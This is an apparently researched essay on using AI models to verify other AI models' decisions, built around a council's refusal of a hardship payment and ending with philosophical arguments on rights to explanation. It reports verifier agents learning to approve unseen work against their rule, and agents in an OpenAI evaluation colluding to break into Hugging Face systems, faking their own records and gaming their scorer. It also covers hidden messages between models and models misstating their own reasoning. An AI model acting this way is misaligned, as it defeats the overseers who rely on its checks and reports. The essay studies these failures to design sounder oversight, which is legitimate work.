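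Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small downloadable ones, at only 0.07. A mixed panel of eleven was worth 3.8 independent judges. But the small models were less accurate, so the panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second data set, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did best.

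Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation can be worth so little. If two verifiers accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two verifiers each accept 10% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.36. Then 4.2% of false claims get past both. Reducing r to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%, while halving each verifier's error rate with r still at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0%.

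Their measurements on 15 downloadable models fit this. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell true claims from false ones. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

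A second model can still find errors that the first one misses. Song Tae-Eun (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One Opus review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, which still left more than 40% undetected. This mixed pair did not find significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews did, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from another company did no better than Opus reviewing its own work. The records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output, which makes the comparison harder to check.

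### Finding shared errors without knowing the answers

Gorbett and colleagues propose a simple test that can prove verifiers share an error even when nobody knows the truth. The council would separately ask each verifier to judge the claim "the lodger was still paying rent in October" and its opposite, "the lodger was no longer paying rent in October". A verifier that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If both verifiers accept both claims, they share an error. In the worst case the researchers measured, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were false.

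The test misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers don't contradict each other. More consistent models therefore produce fewer detectable contradictions, whether or not they are more accurate. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank the claims that both models accepted by how likely they were to be false. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on familiar types of data and about 65% of the time on unfamiliar ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

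Some questions don't need an AI verifier. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a fixed program and an AI judge assessed 120 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks in ordinary software. The program agreed with human assessors on 113 attempts, and the AI judge agreed with them on 95. The program could read the exact state of the application, while the judge had to work it out from screenshots.

Language models seem to be poor at deciding which questions to give to a program. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) took 73 conditions from the rules of a deployed credit agent, 24 of which required judgment. Every model tested tended to claim that a verifier could check things it could not. The sample is too small to show how strong this tendency is, but a council would do better to try a check on known cases than to ask a model whether the check will work.

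### Approval as a habit

A verifier can also stop checking without misjudging the evidence. Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang designed a game in 2026 in which this happens, and *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analysed why. Two AI agents play ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. Each episode goes as follows.

1. Each agent solves a task of its own, such as deciding whether some code contains a bug, and software logs every step.
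2. The agents exchange short messages, which can carry at most about 1,000 characters of a log.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule lets it accept only if it has received the other's complete log.
4. Both agents learn whether each verdict matched the facts, and they earn 10 points for each one that did.
5. Each agent writes a private note for use in later episodes.

The logs never arrive because they usually have between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, so the rule requires both agents to reject every time. They do at first, but the other agent's work is right in 87% of episodes, so an agent that follows the rule usually learns that its verdict was wrong. After a few episodes, one agent wrote in its notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and began to accept. Its partner had drawn the same lesson. Across ten models, agents came to accept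 each other's work without the log in 93.6% of games.

Let p be the probability that the other agent's work is right. An agent that has not seen the log can expect these points from its verdict:

accept: 10p

reject: 10(1 − p)

Accepting work without checking it scores higher on average than rejecting it whenever p, the chance that the work is correct, is above one half. At 87%, accepting earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. The incentive to stop checking therefore grows as the work improves. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than any other model, and its agents accepted each other's unseen work in 82% of episodes. But skill alone doesn't explain this, since Gemma 4 31B was nearly as good at the tasks and its agents did so in only 14%.

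An obvious repair is to punish a verifier for accepting bad work. Luo and colleagues consider a reward of +1 for a verdict that matches the facts and −1 for one that doesn't, with an extra penalty λ for accepting work that is wrong. Accepting unseen work still pays better if

p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) > (1 − p) − p

which simplifies to

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

At 87% the penalty has to exceed about 11 to make an agent reject, and at 99% it would have to exceed 196. To set the penalty, the council would also need to know how often its first model is right, which is what the verifier was meant to find out.

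### Rewarding the evidence

PROVE is a training method that rewards verdicts based on the evidence behind them. The agents still see the original points and feedback during the game, but training adjusts the agents according to a different table.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work right | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

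If the verifier doesn't receive the log, it now earns more by rejecting than by accepting, whatever the value of p. A correct verdict earns more than refusing to look when the log does arrive. A fixed program decides whether it arrived by comparing the messages with the log, so the agents cannot change that decision by arguing.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B, a downloadable model of moderate size, on 192 shorter games. On tasks not used in training, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted unseen work fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The agents solved their own tasks about as often as before. They still accepted 92.3% of the time when they received a complete log, so they had not simply learned to reject. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position.

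These results come from one game with one rule. In a version where the agents could send the whole log, trained agents still accepted work without a complete copy in 33.0% of their verdicts, down from 47.5%. In most of those cases, though, they had received a reformatted or nearly complete log.

The method also requires a rule that states exactly what evidence a verdict needs. For example, the council could require that the verifier approve a refusal only after opening the bank statements. A program can confirm that the verifier opened them, but drawing the right conclusion from them takes judgment, which the verifier can't learn from this reward without reliable examples of right and wrong conclusions.

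### Deliberate coordination

Most agents in the game drifted into approval through their private notes, but some pairs explicitly agreed in their messages to relax the rule. Agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation went much further in July 2026. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but as Luo and colleagues summarise the published reports, they found a way to exchange messages and, without being told to, worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that investigated, concluded that the agents were trying to get the scoring program to pass them on tasks that had no solution.

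Those agents cooperated against a check without their scorer's help, but an AI verifier could collude with the systems it checks. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews experiments in which language models hid messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, and others in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating. An official could therefore read every message between the council's two models, find nothing suspicious, and still be wrong to conclude that the models were independent.

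METR also found that the agents had faked entries in their own records. A verifier should therefore get its evidence from a source that the model under review cannot alter. In Ms A's case, it should use a copy of her bank statements from the bank or from her, not the first model's summary.

### Side deals between people

Economists studied supervisors who side with the people they supervise long before AI verifiers existed. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes an owner, a worker who makes parts, and an engineer who inspects a sample of them and reports the faulty ones. The owner can see only that the parts arrive. Without secret payments, the owner can pay the engineer a flat wage, which leaves no motive to lie, and cut the worker's pay for each reported fault.

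Secret payments ruin this arrangement. The worker gains from a report of no faults and can share the gain with the engineer. In Tirole's example, the report becomes worthless and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer. The conclusion is less bleak if the owner can observe something else related to quality, such as the number of parts customers return, because the engineer's pay can then depend on it.

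Tirole notes that hidden rewards in real organisations are mostly not money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers. In the verification game, approving correct work earned points for both agents, so approval could serve as the favour they exchanged.

### Who pays the auditor?

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide unusually good evidence about how to stop this. Since 1996 the more polluting plants have had to submit yearly reports from private auditors who measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of a proper one, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

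*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, in which a random half of 473 plants came under new rules.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
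- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to do this. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once also reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

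The regulator's powers gave the plants a reason to respond. In the year before the experiment, almost 10% of plants had temporarily lost their utilities as a penalty, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015.

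The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received them all together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor can accept higher pay and still write a false report if nobody repeats the measurements. Repeat measurements alone do little to deter false reports if auditors still attract customers by being known as lenient.

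Financial incentives can affect an AI verifier through the company that sells it. If Ms A's council can drop a verifier that rejects too many drafts, the supplier has a reason to make it lenient. The council could also try several models and keep the one that approves most. A scheme modelled on Gujarat's would have an ombudsman pick the verifier at random from an approved list, a central fund pay for it, and part of the fee depend on its accuracy in repeat checks. The analogy is imperfect because a human auditor can respond to a bonus at the next visit, while a model improves only if its supplier retrains or replaces it. Random selection would also achieve little if all the models on the list made the same mistakes.

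### Spot checks by people

To save time, an institution may have people review only the cases on which two models disagree. Those reviewers would then never see an error that both models made. In the earlier example, where each verifier accepts 10% of false claims and both accept 4.2%, they would miss 42% of the false claims that the first verifier accepted. The sample that people review has to include cases that every model approved.

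The Gujarat engineers went to the plants and took new measurements rather than rereading the auditors' reports. The council could do the equivalent by telephoning Ms A and asking who lives with her. A modest number of such calls would also give the council trusted answers to measure its models' accuracy and shared errors against, as Hossain and colleagues recommend.

If most drafts are right and the council rewards the verifier only for approving drafts that turn out to be right, the council recreates the incentive in the game. The reward should also depend on whether the verifier examined the evidence that the council's rules require.

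### A model that argues the other side

Another possibility is debate, in which a model looks for faults and a judge decides. Researchers have proposed it since 2018 as a way for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version in which a strong model proposes an answer, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. For comparison, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known solutions.

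The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument neither helped nor hurt.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to succeed. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must test the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the pairings where debate failed, judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and questions about hardship have no answer key.

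In Ms A's case, a useful critic would write something like "the statements show no payment from the lodger after April", which the judge or an official can quickly check against the file. A critic that missed the bank statements, as the first model did, would add nothing, and one coordinating with that model would do harm by making it look as if the approval had been challenged.

### Rotation and fresh memories

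Tirole's theory implies that long relationships help supervisors and workers form coalitions. He offers this as one explanation for the use of independent inspectors who move from post to post. Many public agencies rotate their staff for a similar reason. Operators can do the equivalent with an AI verifier, with almost no effort, by deleting its memory or replacing it with another model.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested this in a version of the verification game. He saved 45 games with three models at the point where both agents had accepted unseen work twice, then continued each under changed conditions. After the agents were told that rewards had stopped, pairs still accepted each other's unseen work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, depending on the model. When a new agent replaced one of the pair and there were no rewards, the new agent never accepted unseen work, but its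 experienced partner often still did. With rewards still in place, the new agent soon began accepting unseen work too. Even when it was a different model from its partner, mutual approval returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

Deleting both agents' memories ended the habit completely if the rewards had already stopped, but only delayed it if they continued. With the rewards still in place, new pairs using one of the three models formed the habit within four episodes every time. A warning that named the violation worked well on one model and poorly on the other two.

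The most reliable remedy was to remove the cause by letting the agents send complete logs. When Cahyono did this and planted faults in the work, the agents with the old habit accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. A council that finds its verifier approving everything should therefore first check whether the verifier receives the bank statements.

### Informers

Competition authorities break up cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI agents, such as immunity for the first agent that reports a scheme and hands over its records. They also suggest using separate agents whose only task is to look for and report collusion.

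A reward for reporting could also encourage false reports, so somebody would have to investigate each report. That will often be hard, because two models that always agree may be colluding, may share blind spots, or may both be right. If nobody planned the scheme, it can also be impossible to tell which agent started it.

The threat of punishment, which makes a cartel member want to confess, is also weaker for software. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can slightly alter a penalised model and release it as a new one with a clean record. A penalty on the supplier, or on the council that chose to rely on the model, is harder to escape this way.

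## Can an explanation made for a machine be turned into one for people?

When one model drafts a refusal and another approves it, the text they exchange may be useless to Ms A. Some researchers hope to change this by training a model to write for a much weaker verifier, since a person might also be able to check text that a weak verifier can check.

### Training a model to write for a weaker one

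Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school maths problems with known answers. They first trained a large model only to get the answers right. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

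The researchers then trained the models with a prover-verifier game, in which a large model, the prover, learns to convince a smaller one, the verifier. Most of the verifiers had used between a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover. Each round goes as follows.

1. The researchers train the verifier on right and wrong solutions to the same problems, so that it learns to score the right ones higher.
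2. They train the prover in two roles, which it receives in its instructions. In the "helpful" role it earns most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role it earns most for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. They stop when the sneaky solutions score as well as the helpful ones.
4. They add the new solutions to the training material and train a fresh verifier, which can now learn from the latest tricks.

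Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones often had a single flaw, such as an equation that did not match the words of the problem. For example, if a problem asks how many unbroken eggs are left after someone buys three boxes of twelve and five eggs break, a sneaky solution might calculate 3 × 12 + 5 = 41. The arithmetic is correct, but the five broken eggs should be subtracted.

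Over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written maths, and were correct far more often. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model helped people as well. The same training made the sneaky solutions harder for people to catch, although that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

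About 60% of the readable solutions were correct, compared with about 80% of those from the model trained only for accuracy, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. A council that accepted it would make more wrong decisions in order to explain them better.

### A separate translator

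Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They train a solver only to get the right answers and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator is told the right answer so that it can argue for a wrong one.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A prover trained with a version of the older method was right 22.3% of the time. The experiment used an old model with 7 billion parameters, so the 22.3% is not comparable with the 60% in the earlier work. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the older method may also have done poorly because its prover had no space to work on a problem before writing the solution for the verifier.

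The translations generally became shorter and better organised, but the experiment included no tests with people, so it does not show that anyone found them easier to check.

The translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers (43% here), and the verifier has to catch them. During training, the translator was not rewarded for making wrong answers convincing. Developers can train it this way only where they know the right answers, so the method can't be used for hardship payments.

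### The right answer by another route

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, as it did in 99.8% of their tests. Usually, a faithful explanation must describe what produced the decision, which is a much stronger requirement.

The difference does little harm in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it. Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility lets a reader verify a solution while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". But the difference matters in law, where American courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency relied on, and the CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied".

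Suppose a model refuses Ms A's hardship payment mainly because she wrote her application in poor English. A translator explains the refusal in a clear letter about her income. The AI verifier approves the letter because every figure in it is right and her income alone could justify a refusal. Ms A then argues about her income in her appeal, and nobody examines the real cause.

A model can give a misleading account of its own work in the same way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60". When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method gives the right answer and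 is easy to check, but the model's account left out the shortcut it had used.

### Do models state their real reasons?

To test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, researchers often plant a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

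Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 downloadable models with 498 questions and six types of hint. Depending on the model, they acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer 39.7% to 89.9% of the time. In a separate keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. A council would normally send Ms A the final answer, so a letter might omit a cause recorded in the notes.

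These percentages depend on how cases are classified. Young found that three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model may omit a hint because it had too little computation to write a full record, so the omission does not necessarily make the record false. The reason for the omission matters for judging the model, but Ms A would be missing the same information either way.

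Exam questions with hints also differ from decisions about people. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested something closer to such decisions by asking seven models to decide on invented loan applications, university applications and real-looking CVs. They changed one detail at a time and looked for details that shifted a model's decisions but that it didn't mention in its reasons. They found at least one such detail for every model.

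In the loan test, adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than members of the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, each explanation would have looked reasonable by itself, but the refusal treated the applicant's debts as decisive while the approval treated them as outweighed by good credit.

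Three of the seven models approved applicants with better English more often, by 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points, usually without giving the applicant's English as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that an unstated influence is not always improper, and that their variations may have changed more than the intended detail. Still, a refusal like the one in the hypothetical case of Ms A's hardship payment is a realistic risk.

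Giving her the complete working notes would not solve the problem, because readers can't easily tell which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted models 50 times from each step of their reasoning and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model checked for a mistake twice, in nearly the same words. The first check made no difference, but the second found a wrong sign, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read such solutions picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best score the measurements would allow.

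Newer models may not make it easier to turn a machine's explanation into one for people. Anthropic describes the reasoning text of its Mythos 5 model as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than its earlier models' text. It also reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, so a firm tone in a decision letter is weak evidence that the decision was clear-cut.

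A more direct way to test a stated reason is to change the factor presented as decisive and check whether the decision changes as the reasoning implies. *Position* (2026), which proposes training language models for self-consistency, describes this test. If a letter gives the lodger's payments as the reason for a refusal, the council can remove them from the file and run the model again. If the result is still a refusal, the payments were not decisive. This test can expose a false reason, but it cannot find a cause that the letter doesn't mention.

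### Letting a person check small pieces

Another approach is to have a person check the model's answer without seeing how the model found it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the theory of interactive proofs for this purpose. The person asks for evidence for the model's claim one small piece at a time and checks each piece, rejecting the claim at the first failure and accepting it if enough checks pass.

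The theory has to allow for human mistakes. Three numbers describe a single check:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest model supplies adequate evidence for a true claim.

In the worst case, a false claim always passes when the person makes a mistake. Its chance of passing one check is then at most

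p = 1 − c(1 − q)

If these numbers stay the same for n checks, the two error bounds are

P(accept a false claim) ≤ pⁿ

P(accept a true claim) ≥ (ac)ⁿ

More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass but give a true claim more chances to fail, so a review can be too short or too long. The first bound holds even if the model adapts its answers to deceive the person, as long as q and c are correct for every answer it might give.

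Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a model claims that multiplying A by B gives C, where a slash separates the rows:

A = (1 2 / 3 4)

B = (2 0 / 1 3)

C = (4 6 / 10 13)

The last number in C should be 12. The person can check C without redoing the whole multiplication. They pick a random column of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same column. For the column (0, 1), multiplying by B gives (0, 3) and then multiplying by A gives (6, 12), but multiplying by C gives (6, 13), so the claim fails. For (1, 0), both routes give (4, 10) and the check misses the error. However large the grids are, the check catches a wrong C at least half the time, so q is ½.

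The calculation uses grids of 20 rows and 20 columns. The goal is to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. The assumed value of c is just over 0.99 for a small check and about 0.94 for redoing the full multiplication with the same tools and total effort.

| Review | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least | Meets both targets? |
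|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five small checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

Four small checks would miss the first target and six would miss the second. The advantage over the full multiplication depends on the assumed values. When Zhang and colleagues halve their assumed mental load for the full multiplication, it also meets both targets.

They did not measure how reliably people do such checks. In their simulations, one language model defended an answer and another questioned it, with no people taking part. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were right 93.5% of the time when Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted them unchanged, and 51.1% of the time otherwise. On a harder set, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and 25.0% of the right ones. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), which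 reports the original runs, warns that the formal guarantees do not carry over when language models play both roles.

Random checks also work badly when an error may be in only one place. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model outputs the claim that a conference timetable meets 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has to be in two rooms at once. If the timetable breaks only one requirement, a random check has a 1% chance of finding the problem. With c at 0.9, the organiser would need 332 successful checks to reach the 5% target, so going through the whole list once would be quicker.

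An error in Ms A's record is like the broken requirement, because a lodger who has moved out makes one entry wrong and leaves the others correct. If the record has a dozen entries, she should read all of them. She would also be checking whether the record itself is correct, which is outside the theory. The theory treats the records as fixed and covers only whether the claim agrees with them.

### A letter that matches the decision

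The council used a fixed rule to decide Ms A's ordinary housing benefit claim, so it doesn't need a model to guess at the reasons. It can send the kind of letter described earlier, with a proof attached. The proof can show that some of the letter's content is correct, but people have to judge the rest.

| Sentence in the letter | What a proof can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
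| "We refused your claim." | The committed rule gives a refusal for the committed record | That the rule is lawful |
| "We counted £310 a week of your own income and £60 from a lodger." | The record contains these amounts, and the rule counted no others | That the lodger still pays |
| "Without the lodger's payments, we would have granted it." | The same rule grants the claim when those payments are removed | That this is the most useful thing to tell her |
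| "We count these payments because they help with your rent." | The rule counts them | That this is a good reason for counting them |

Such a proof would make it harder to send someone an explanation that contradicts the real assessment, as Dun & Bradstreet appears to have done. The proof in the second row also limits what the letter can leave out, so the council could not hide a third source of income.

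Even giving a simple "because" is difficult. Ms A's claim would also have succeeded under the rule if she had kept the lodger and lost her own £310. The rule treats the two amounts alike, so choosing to mention the lodger requires knowing that lodgers move out and that few people want to give up their income to qualify for benefit.

Somebody must also connect the words to the formulas. The council could do this once by having a welfare lawyer approve a set of standard sentences and the formula behind each. Software could then fill in the amounts and produce a proof for every letter. If a standard sentence didn't match its formula, for example because it used "weekly income" loosely, it would mislead everyone who received it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same specification gap in their own method.

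A letter about the hardship payment is much harder to support, because a language model made that decision. A proof could show that the council used the model it had committed to, as ExpProof does for a bank's list of influential features, and that this model produced both the refusal and the letter. It would not show that the reasons in the letter caused the refusal.

For more evidence, the council could run the same model on altered versions of the file, once without the lodger's payments and once with the application rewritten in better English. It would need to repeat each run if the model's answers vary. Proofs could show that the council had not switched models or left out runs it had promised to report. These tests would cover only the influences somebody thought to test, so they could not prove that the letter names every important cause.

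Other sentences in that letter may not be based on a formula. If the model writes "your circumstances are not exceptional", software can prove which model wrote the sentence and which file it used. But reasonable officials could still judge differently whether Ms A's circumstances are exceptional.

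## When is an explanation that people can understand indispensable?

Turning a machine's account of a decision into an honest letter takes work, and nobody can yet do it reliably for a language model's decisions, so it matters whether people need the letter at all. To set technical failures aside, suppose that the council's checker never accepts a false claim and that the formula means exactly what the council intended. Ms A then knows for certain that the council's rule leads to a refusal on the record the council holds, though that record can still be wrong. Several philosophers and lawyers would say that the council still owes someone an explanation in words, but they disagree about who is owed one and what it must contain.

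### Treating people as able to reason

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in 2007 that people have a right to reasons from government because they are capable of reasoning. Kochan (2026), in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving*, quotes his central claim that to live under unreasoned authority is "to be treated as a mere object of the law or political power". Mashaw considers the right to reasons fundamental, and holds that people would have it even if reasons did nothing to keep officials in check.

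A perfect proof resolves part of Mashaw's complaint, since Ms A can be sure that no official refused her on a whim. But a ticket barrier also follows its rule without fail when it rejects an expired card, and no passenger would feel that anyone had reasoned with them. The proof gives Ms A nothing to accept or dispute. Because Mashaw objects to how the council treats her, his objection would hold even if the refusal were right, and a more reliable checker would not remove it.

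The argument gives less guidance on how much the council must say. If the council had published its rule and reasons, one line applying the rule to Ms A might show her enough respect. Some readable letters would also fail the test. Sending her a paragraph of boilerplate that no official believes arguably treats her worse than telling her frankly that a computer applied a rule.

Giving reasons also has practical benefits, and a proof can provide some of them. Kochan notes that officials who state a reason commit themselves to it in later cases, and that reasons let outsiders see whether officials treat people equally. As long as the council keeps the same rule, its commitment and proofs serve both purposes more strictly than prose could.

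### Planning a life and correcting mistakes

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases the right on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to have a say in the rules, adjust their behaviour to them, and get mistakes corrected. This interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. used to find weak teachers and decide whom to fire. Teachers who were fired could find nobody to explain why.

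She argues that people who want to get a mistake corrected or influence a rule need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To adjust their behaviour, they need to know the rule and something about what tends to produce the result it rewards.

Even a sound proof provides none of this while the rule stays secret. Suppose Ms A, who has £310 a week of her own, is thinking of letting her spare room again. The limit is £350, so she would lose her benefit if she charged £60 a week but keep it if she charged £35, and she can't find this out from the file.

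Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows why people may need an explanation they can understand in order to correct mistakes. To find people who had received too much in benefits, the government's software spread their yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits while earning nothing for the other half, the software would assign them an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight. It would then treat them as having earned money while on benefits and might demand repayment. A proof that the software had averaged correctly would have been valid for every false debt of this kind. According to Vredenburgh, campaigns that publicised the method enabled people to correct such mistakes without knowing the details of their own case.

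Stewart's count of disputes suggests that people need evidence more than explanations. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder. Behm had some evidence, because a friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed an official complaint. Vredenburgh thinks most people in Behm's position without such a father would have done nothing. Stewart's figures can't show whether she is right, because they include only disputes that somebody started.

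Few people can master the rules of every institution they deal with, so Vredenburgh wants people to have free expert help. She cites a pilot programme in Indiana that automated decisions on welfare eligibility. Claimants could previously ring a caseworker and ask which paper or signature was missing. Under the new system they had nobody to call and received notices citing "failure to cooperate", which were in plain English but nearly as useless as Ms A's file.

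Vredenburgh accepts that the expert can sometimes be an AI system, so her argument doesn't require Ms A to understand everything herself. But somebody on Ms A's side must understand the rule, and nobody can advise her on it if the council keeps it secret.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases, or to most kinds of explanation. Vredenburgh defends a narrower right than her title suggests. It doesn't apply where the stakes are low. Where they are high, she demands the most from institutions that impose harms or distribute entitlements, and allows vaguer explanations from those that hand out benefits such as jobs.

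### A public that can see how it is governed

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that those who govern must follow proper procedures and have a right to govern. His publicity requirement adds that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether they meet both conditions. Those who govern therefore owe an explanation to the whole political community, of which Ms A is one member.

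Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. When someone orders a passer-by to pick up litter, the passer-by can't tell whether that person is a constable or an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority. A machine check would solve this problem. If the town gave each constable a digitally signed certificate, anyone could confirm the appointment with a phone, and would only need to understand that the town had appointed this person.

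Another of Lazar's examples is harder to answer with a machine check. Someone bases every decision on a horoscope and, by luck, does well. Lazar thinks this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The residents of a town whose secret rules always came with valid proofs would be in a similar position. Their council might govern well, but they could neither endorse nor reject the reasons behind what it did in their name.

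Lazar wants institutions to be able to show, if called on, which rule they applied, what evidence they used, who was responsible and whether they treated like cases alike. He doesn't ask for technical detail or for a letter about every decision. Where openness would help people cheat, he would accept a private explanation to elected representatives. The council could probably satisfy him by explaining its rule to a committee of councillors, and Ms A might still receive nothing she could read. Mashaw's argument or Vredenburgh's better supports her claim to a letter.

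### Would people rather have the right answer?

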